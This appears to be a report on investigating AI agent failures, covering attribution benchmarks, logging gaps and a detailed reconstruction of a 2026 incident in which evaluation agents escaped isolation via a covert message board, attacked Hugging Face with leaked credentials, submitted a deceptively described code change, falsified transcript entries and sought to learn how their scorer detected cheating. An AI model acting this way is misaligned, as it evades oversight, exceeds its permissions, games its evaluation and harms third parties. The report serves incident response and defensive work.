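Suppose the agent sends the list in 12 of 20 unchanged runs and in none of 20 runs without the sentence. That is good evidence that the sentence makes the leak much more likely, even if no run reproduces the original word for word. The leak could still happen without the sentence. If it happened in one out of seven such runs on average, a set of 20 runs would show no leak about 5% of the time.

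Repeated runs can also help distinguish a model error from a goal. If the agent sends the list in most runs when the invoice is harmless and the request is clear, the cause is a stable tendency of the model or its instructions rather than a rare slip. The count doesn't show the purpose behind that tendency, and replays can't show who typed the clerk's prompt.

The altered history must also match the surrounding files and accounts. If the agent had already changed the customer file, a test that removed the cause from its history but left the file changed would create a situation that never existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would need a state saved before the change to measure the full effect.

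### Experiments on finding the decisive step

Researchers have tested whether AI models can do part of this work by reading the record of a failed run. They usually ask the model to find the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and to identify the agent responsible for it.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People marked the decisive step in each run, and the model being tested has to find it. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models of the time generally scored below 10%. The paper's own small model, trained on failures that the researchers created or tested by replaying runs, beat much larger models by up to 18%.

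Later models do better, as the table shows, but they still miss the decisive step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. The scores come from Zheng and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
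| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | An agent that searches the trace | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | The same | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and replay | The same, with re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

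The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on the short runs, slightly higher than Claude Opus 5, and the two tied on the long ones. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the long-run scores are consistent with a test of only 28 runs, in which one answer would change a score by 3.6 percentage points.

DeFA first traces which steps used information from which earlier steps. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. The retrieved table included the film *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison left it out. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, which matched the human label. This was possible only because the record contained both the table and the text of the comparison.

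Who&When often lacks such inputs, since it records what the agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its cases cannot be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that also preserves each agent's input, the configuration and the tool logs. Restoring this information raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30.3%, and being able to re-run the system added only three more points. This suggests that saving these records matters more than being able to re-run the system.

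People don't always agree on the answer either. Before discussing difficult cases, TraceElephant's human annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Definitions differ as well. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent is supposed to catch it but doesn't, Chen and colleagues blame the second agent. A company that blamed the original mistake would mark that answer wrong.

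The high scores on Who&When Pro should be read with more caution. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes performance on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro as "nearly saturated". *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by replaying a successful run up to some step and then injecting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known.

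But Xu and Gao found that some injected errors can be recognised without understanding the run. A simple word-based classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time found the faulty step in every run of the text-game agent and in 95% of runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found the faulty step in only 59% of the text-game runs. In a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. A tool that does well on injected errors may therefore do much worse in a real investigation.

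Most of these benchmarks also assume that one of the agent's steps is to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Even when a step is to blame, identifying it only partly explains the failure. The agent in the invoice example was supposed to read the PDF, so its first mistake was opening the customer file. A tool that identified that step would still have to find the sentence in the PDF that led to it.

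### Records that reveal a failure but not its origin

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a record reveal where a failure began. In their simulated tasks, an agent system has to update a particular item, such as a customer's order. The researchers plant a reference to the wrong order at an early step. Nothing appears wrong until a later step looks up the reference, a tool updates the wrong order and a final check fails.

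Five models received different versions of the same 312 runs, 216 of which contained a fault. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting failures and the share of faults they traced to the correct step. F1 penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

| Version of the record | Detecting a failure (F1) | Finding its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content replaced with "REDACTED" | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
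| Metadata | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Generic OTel-style fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

With the OTel-style fields, 99% of the answers named the step at which the wrong order changed. In the invoice example, the equivalent mistake would be to blame the email and overlook the PDF. When Zhu and Pu restored everything except the agent's choice of reference, every model still failed to find the origin. The tasks are artificial, but the models also scored zero on 218 TraceElephant runs without the content. With it, they found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of the runs.

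Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs with different origins but exactly the same visible record, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none when told to rule out the alternatives first. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.5's rate from 87.5% to 38.9% but did not help DeepSeek or Qwen. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask what other causes fit the records, even when the model confidently names one.

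### What public accounts leave out

Investigators could compare a new incident with earlier ones, but published accounts often don't explain how those incidents happened. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, including attacks, accidents and vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, but details that would help explain the event are often missing or unclear.

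| Detail | Records in which it is missing or unclear | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool access | 487 | 100% |
| Whether a safeguard held or failed | 390 | 80% |
| The type of trigger | 113 | 23% |
| Whether the agent itself acted | 113 | 23% |

The two counts of 113 come from separate fields. The first covers triggers that Kumar and colleagues categorized as "other", some of which may be known but unusual. The second covers records in which the agent's role is debatable. Depending on how one resolves those cases, real harm occurred in 27% to 42% of the events in which an agent acted.

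A company may know more about an incident than its public account shows, because it may leave out details that are sensitive or embarrassing. Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually omit written reasoning for similar reasons. Without these details, outsiders cannot check the stated cause.

An investigator should not assume an attack, since the registry has 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in real use and 92 of failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. These counts can't be used to estimate the odds that a new incident was an attack, because they depend on what people chose to publish and where the researchers looked. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

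## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from two sides

Public accounts of agent incidents are rarely detailed, but three groups investigated the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and published their findings. Hugging Face examined the attack on its own systems. OpenAI examined the agents, which it had been running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed OpenAI's records for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research.

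OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the agents without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

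While looking for other ways to pass, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and reach the internet through it. They found Hugging Face users' credentials openly available online, exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, and had access to parts of its production systems from 11 to 13 July.

| Investigation | Main evidence | What it lacked |
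|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions, and its own platform logs | OpenAI's transcripts |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, security alerts, and records from Artifactory and the network | Until 20 July, any known link to Hugging Face |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Exact times for most actions, and direct access to OpenAI's systems |

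### The log Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a log of more than 17,000 events. By then, the company had concluded that an autonomous system carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it.

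A fuller technical timeline followed on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of this evidence came from a code-testing sandbox run by an outside party, a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over the sandbox and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from it. They matched the log entries to commands and to answers submitted to the evaluation, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs.

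Without the sandbox's logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about how the attack began. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the company noze, gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
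| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's production servers to the early morning of 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions happened before then, when Hugging Face's logs could have contained only traces of the agents' work, such as the use of exposed credentials.

The recovered log is incomplete because Hugging Face obtained only some of the sandbox's records. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads and split them into pieces, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them. The agents also had administrator rights on the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. Hugging Face could use its own records to confirm only the actions that reached its systems.

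The account also changed as the investigation continued. Elastic notes that the 27 July timeline, released eleven days after the first disclosure, clarified the two routes the agents used to get in.

### Hosted models that blocked the analysis

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

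Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Analysis agents using it went through the whole log to build a timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. The model ran on the company's own computers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials in it stayed there.

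The METR and Redwood reviewers had a similar problem inside OpenAI. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and its cybersecurity filters initially interfered with the work. OpenAI gave them access without the filters, which Wijk and colleagues describe as crucial. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with the providers it tried. It advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

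### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's security systems raised three relevant alerts, two of them before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date | What triggered the alert | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Software was probing network ports in the research environment | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
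| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under heavy use by agents | An unauthorised user account and changed settings, which indicated that someone had gained administrator access | It took Artifactory offline, built a replacement and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to Artifactory were making unusual identity-related requests | Agents had gained wide access within the research environment | It stopped the active ExploitGym runs and continued investigating |

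The first two alerts came before the intrusion, but they revealed the behaviour that led to it. The responders on 27 June identified the message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of how important the agents' communication was. In late May, another internal team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet. The company therefore had much of the relevant information, but the people who held it did not put it together.

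The response to the 5 July alert focused on the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. OpenAI blocked that route, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming. They had set up a new message board by that afternoon.

The early activity was harder to interpret because many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. If a log entry recorded only that credential, investigators could not tell from the entry which agent had acted. The credential also allowed agents to write files, so they could post on the first message board without exploiting any flaw. A rule that looked for unauthorised accounts would have missed those posts.

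OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Agents on the new board chose their own names, so a name did not prove which agent had posted a message. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. The METR and Redwood reviewers were initially unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its sender.

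The agents' written reasoning contained more direct evidence. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

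### How the two investigations connected

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes how the connection emerged on 20 July:

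1. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an outside account, on a platform that the report calls Organization 1.
2. Among the files preserved from that account, they found Hugging Face credentials, so they contacted Hugging Face.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident.
4. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

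The three matches differ in strength. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The password for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. The name of an internal OpenAI system was much less likely to appear in an unrelated attack. Together, the three matches were unlikely to be a coincidence.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also highlights the moment OpenAI discovered its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By OpenAI's dates, this was a week after the attack ended. According to the sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and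 someone had alerted the FBI.

No common task identifier linked the two companies' records. If Hugging Face had kept its incident private, or if OpenAI had deleted the files from the outside account without examining them, the connection could have taken much longer to find.

### Estimating how much was missing

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most were fragments of files, which agents had split to fit the board's length limit. The reviewers identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

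On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They could trace only three of the fifteen sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen and, after a larger test, estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

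OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. It selected these with a simpler search for any transcript from the evaluation that mentioned the message board's location. The reviewers repeated their test with 100 randomly chosen messages.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Probably found the agent, but not the action | 6 |
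| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. The sample supports the first figure, but only narrowly. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have about a 4% chance of including at most one of them.

The test was possible because the message board provided a separate record of actions to check against the transcripts. But the board recorded only messages, so the test could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting. Agents also communicated in other places, although OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of their messages within Artifactory.

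The board may not have been intact when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The reviewers saw agents trying to delete messages but found no successful deletions. They consider significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out.

### Missing times and lost stretches of work

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time to reconstruct the missing times, so the reviewers estimated them. They looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced in time.

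Suppose an agent sees the time 14:00:00 at step 200 and 14:10:00 at step 240. The method places step 210 at 14:02:30. But if one of the first ten steps was a program that ran for eight minutes, step 210 happened at about 14:08:30. That six-minute error could reverse the order of two agents' actions, and an investigator might then credit the wrong agent with a discovery.

The reviewers tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Real errors were probably larger on average, because known times tend to cluster and the test could not measure errors in stretches without any.

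The reviewers' estimates for major events agree well with OpenAI's records. The reviewers place the first leak from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI places it at 04:38. The reviewers place the first command that an agent ran on those servers at about 16:00, and OpenAI places it at 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the reviewers used both companies' timelines for some technical details.

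Other gaps arose when an agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in, reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the agent's recent transcript and its memory of that work, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see its own messages but did not remember sending them. The reviewers estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also appear to end early.

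Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three reviewers to read in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts, label behaviour and write summaries, then checked selected passages themselves. The reviewers estimate that this used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

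The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The writing was often hard to follow, and the agents frequently failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

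The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

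GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack used it. The reviewers found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using GLM-5.2, which came from a different developer, though that model could still have made ordinary mistakes.

The published accounts disagree even on details that should be clear from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says that the agent found 14. The reviewers could not have examined so much material in the time they had without AI, but it is sensible to treat an AI-written summary as a guide to the transcripts and to check any important claim against the original text.

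### Different explanations of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the evaluation. This fitted the evidence it had, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar evaluation. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a somewhat different conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to produce the passing answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

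This conclusion rests partly on an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might download another agent's transcript to copy its solution, to find out how the scorer had treated it, or both.

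The stolen datasets are therefore consistent with both explanations, and only the written reasoning favours one over the other. Re-running the agents with different beliefs about the scorer might have helped test the cause, but the reviewers could not use the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, which was a reasonable safety measure, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

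Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues count about 700 participants. The agents used the same outside sandbox, so its logs alone may not have shown how many there were.

### The terms of the outside review

Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's cooperation as an excellent precedent for independent investigations. The company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made nine researchers available for questions and raised the limits on how fast the reviewers could run their analysis. It also invited the reviewers back twice when they said their data was incomplete.

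The review was nevertheless limited in time and scope. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. If the review had ended then, its conclusions would have relied on a selection that turned out to contain less than a third of the relevant activity. The agreement limited the review to seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' later activity inside its systems. The reviewers therefore could not assess why staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, or whether OpenAI should have recognised the connection to Hugging Face sooner.

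OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, and it limited how much raw reasoning the reviewers could quote. The reviewers say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

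In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the few points OpenAI had published. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, a month after Hugging Face's.

### OpenAI's later log review and Services Australia

After the incident, OpenAI used AI to search the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The search moved the start of the timeline back by months. OpenAI now dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April and the first message asking for help to 12 May. It also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. If OpenAI had kept these records for only 30 days, nearly all the evidence from April and May would have been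 gone when it began investigating in July.

Six groups of independent investigators have since found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to a Reuters report described in PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. They found that agents had used more than ten additional websites to communicate during a test that barred them from posting online. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity when Reuters asked about the findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review had missed these sites or OpenAI had found them but not made them public.

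On 18 June, an agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. The affected agency, Services Australia, learned of it on 10 September, 15 days after OpenAI published its technical report. The report's timeline has entries for 17 and 26 June but none for 18 June. It covers only events related to the Hugging Face incident, so the omission does not show whether OpenAI already knew about the Australian case.

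The attackers took thousands of actions against Hugging Face over a few days. Hugging Face noticed the activity itself and recovered some of the attackers' logs. Services Australia, the other victim, had to investigate one episode almost three months later, by which time some of its logs may have expired.

### How far the case applies to ordinary companies

The incident is poor evidence of how often a company's office agents would attack someone else. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, had given some agents impossible tasks and was using a research model that it did not plan to release. In OpenAI's own tests after the incident, using the harness and instructions from its products reduced the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100.

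The investigators also had better evidence than most companies could expect. OpenAI had built the models, ran the agents and held the transcripts, so no customer's zero-data-retention contract limited what it could examine. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model during an emergency.

An ordinary investigation would usually be much smaller. A company that suspects one agent session may have a single transcript to read, and a person could check an AI's summary of it line by line. The analysis would cost little even at the reviewers' average of $300 per transcript, and getting the transcript would probably be harder than analyzing it.

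The mistakes in handling the early alerts, however, did not depend on an unusually capable model. Any company can let many agents share a credential, or fix a software flaw without finding out why an agent was looking for one. Giving each agent its own credential would help with the first problem. For the second, whoever investigates an alert about an agent should be able to read that agent's transcript and stop its work.

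Companies can also prepare for the problem Hugging Face had with hosted models. Those without the hardware to run a large model can send their provider a sample attack log before an incident. If the provider's filters block it, they will have time to arrange an exemption or find another model.

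## Why platforms and their customers log less than investigators need

OpenAI could investigate its agents because it had kept their transcripts. Most companies that use agents depend on records that a vendor makes available and that they choose to pay for and keep. Vendors publish their prices and default settings but often don't explain them, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons.

### Audit logs as a feature of larger plans

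Anthropic and OpenAI sell small companies plans that include agents but not the vendor's compliance records. According to Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, a standard seat on either plan costs $20 a month on annual billing and a premium seat costs $100. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists audit logs and the Compliance API among the features that the larger plan adds. OpenAI offers its compliance platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers.

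| Plan | Seats | Records the customer can get from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | 2 to 150 | Cowork events through OTel, if the customer sets up a collector |
| Claude Enterprise | At least 20, or 50 through the sales team | The same events, audit logs, and session transcripts through the Compliance API |
| Claude Platform | No seats; customers pay for usage | Activity feed, without prompts or responses |
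| ChatGPT Business | 2 to 200 | No compliance platform and no self-service data export |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Through the sales team | Compliance logs, for 30 days |
| Microsoft 365 with Audit (Standard) | Depends on the subscription | Copilot interactions, without the text, for 180 days |

Claude Enterprise has a 20-seat minimum, so a very small company may have to buy more seats than it has employees. In May 2026, Tech.co, a business technology site, listed the price as $20 per seat per month, with usage charged separately. A firm of five would pay $1,200 a year for standard Team seats, but at least $4,800 plus usage for Enterprise. A firm of 50 would pay the same seat fees on either plan, and its bill would differ mainly because only the Team price includes a usage allowance.

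Privacy may explain part of the difference between plans. On ChatGPT Business, administrators cannot see members' private chats by default, and a compliance feed would give them that access. Privacy is a weak explanation for limiting Anthropic's audit logs to Enterprise, because according to Anthropic those logs leave out the titles and text of chats, although they can include IP addresses and device identifiers. Engineering doesn't explain the limit either, since Anthropic already produces the logs. The most likely reason is commercial, since large companies need audit records and can pay for them, so the records help sell the larger plan. The cost of supporting an audit feed for small customers may also matter.

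Anthropic offers the OTel export on both plans, so even a small customer on the Team plan can collect prompts and tool arguments if it turns on content capture. However, someone has to run the collector, and a five-person firm is unlikely to have anyone whose job that is.

Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains that, even on an Enterprise plan, only an organisation's Primary Owner can turn the API on, and Admins cannot see the settings page. This restriction protects employees from an administrator who wants to read their chats, but a security team may discover that the API is off and have no authority to turn it on.

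### Microsoft's paid audit logs

A 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service shows what can happen when a vendor charges extra for an important log. In May and June of that year, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it create access tokens that the service accepted as genuine. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

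According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June, and the next day one of their detection rules raised several alerts. The rule used `MailItemsAccessed`, a log of access to mailboxes. At the time, only customers with Microsoft's premium audit product, which the State Department had paid for, could see that log.

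The department reported its findings to Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft then identified 21 other victims. A victim without the premium product could not have run the same rule, although the intruders were reading its mail in the same way. Even with the log, the department's analysts still had to judge whether the alerts were worth investigating, because they resembled normal activity and the rule had raised false alarms before.

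On 19 July, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give customers more logs at no extra cost. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed records of email access, more than 30 other types of log data, and a default retention period of 180 days, double the previous one. The week of criticism that TechTarget's *Microsoft to expand free cloud logging following recent hacks* cites as the reason for the announcement was only part of the cause, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been working with Microsoft on the change for over a year. The breach probably hastened a decision that was already under discussion.

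Microsoft began rolling out the change to customers in September 2023 and extended it over several months. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a guide to using the new logs in investigations. By then, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that the practice of charging extra for detailed logs "should stop."

Microsoft still charges for longer retention. When it expanded the free logs, it kept a one-year default for premium customers, with an option to extend retention to ten years, and gave them faster access through its programming interface. A company that discovers an intrusion after seven months could therefore have a complete log with the premium product but none with the standard one.

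Microsoft follows a similar pattern, but it separates its own AI products from other companies'. The standard product includes audit records for Copilot and for agents built in Copilot Studio. Records for other companies' AI applications are off by default and cost extra. *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (Mitra, 2025) gives the price as $15 per million records and names ChatGPT Enterprise as one such application. In April 2026, Microsoft also began charging by usage for signals of risky employee behaviour in other companies' AI applications, while existing licences still cover the Copilot signals.

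These prices favour Copilot over its competitors, perhaps intentionally. But Copilot customers already pay Microsoft for the product that generates the records, while ChatGPT customers pay OpenAI. Mitra's explanation is that Microsoft designed its older per-user prices for data closely tied to individual users, and that AI applications need prices based on volume.

The price is unlikely to deter many companies. At one record per interaction, 10,000 interactions a day would cost $4.50 a month. Billing is a more serious obstacle because someone has to set it up before the incident. Mitra warned that these features would stop working on 30 June 2025 for customers who had not linked an Azure subscription, so a company that missed this step could lose its records.

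Analysing records can cost much more than collecting them. On the same price list, Microsoft charged $25 per 10,000 events that its insider-risk software processed, or $2,500 per million. A company that can afford to store every record may therefore pay to analyse only a few of them.

### How much a full record would take up

Agents produce far more text than ordinary software because the harness resends the whole context to the model at every step. If an agent makes 200 model calls during a task and the context averages 200 KB, a log that copies every context in full would take up 40 MB. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would have to store 400 GB a day.

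Almost all of that is repetition. If only 4 KB of each context is new, the company could use deduplication to store only the new text, which would reduce the volume by a factor of 50, to 800 KB per task and 8 GB a day.

Microsoft's April 2025 price for its premium legal-search product, $20 per gigabyte stored per month, gives a rough idea of the cost. This is not a SIEM price, and SIEM vendors often charge for data received rather than data stored, but any price based on volume would produce the same ratio. The table assumes the company keeps 30 days of logs.

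| What the company stores | Per task | Per day | After 30 days | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every context in full | 40 MB | 400 GB | 12,000 GB | $240,000 |
| Only the new text | 0.8 MB | 8 GB | 240 GB | $4,800 |
| The new text, plus a list of what each context contained | 1.12 MB | 11.2 GB | 336 GB | $6,720 |

The second option saves the most money but makes it hard to establish what was in the model's context at each step. The agent read or produced 800 KB of new text during the task, but its context held only about 200 KB at a time, so the harness must have removed or summarised older text. By the last call, the context could have contained at most a quarter of the new text. If the log does not show which quarter, an investigator cannot tell whether a planted sentence from an early step was still there when the agent sent the email.

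The third option solves this by recording each context as a list of references. If the harness divides the text into 4 KB pieces, each context contains 50 of them. A SHA-256 hash can identify each piece in 32 bytes, so the list for one call takes up 1.6 KB and the lists for the whole task take up 320 KB. The investigator can rebuild any context by fetching its pieces in order. The harness could also record a hash of the complete context, which the investigator would use to confirm that the rebuilt version is exact.

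Deduplication also makes a lost record more damaging. When a log stores the full context of every model call, a missing entry affects only one call, and the investigator can recover most of its text from the calls before and after it. A deduplicated log stores each piece of text only once. If the harness removes the oldest text first, a piece stays in the context for 50 calls, and losing it leaves the same gap in all 50. A company that deduplicates its logs should therefore keep a second copy, which would still cost far less than storing every context in full.

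Volume is a good reason not to send full contexts to a SIEM. Sending them would also achieve little with Splunk's default limit of 10,000 bytes per line, which would keep only the first 5% of each 200 KB record. In many harnesses, that part contains the same tool definitions and standing instructions every time. But volume is a much weaker reason not to keep the text anywhere. A company could put deduplicated transcripts in ordinary file storage and send only the metadata to the SIEM, as long as both contain the session and prompt identifiers.

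### Customers' logging budgets

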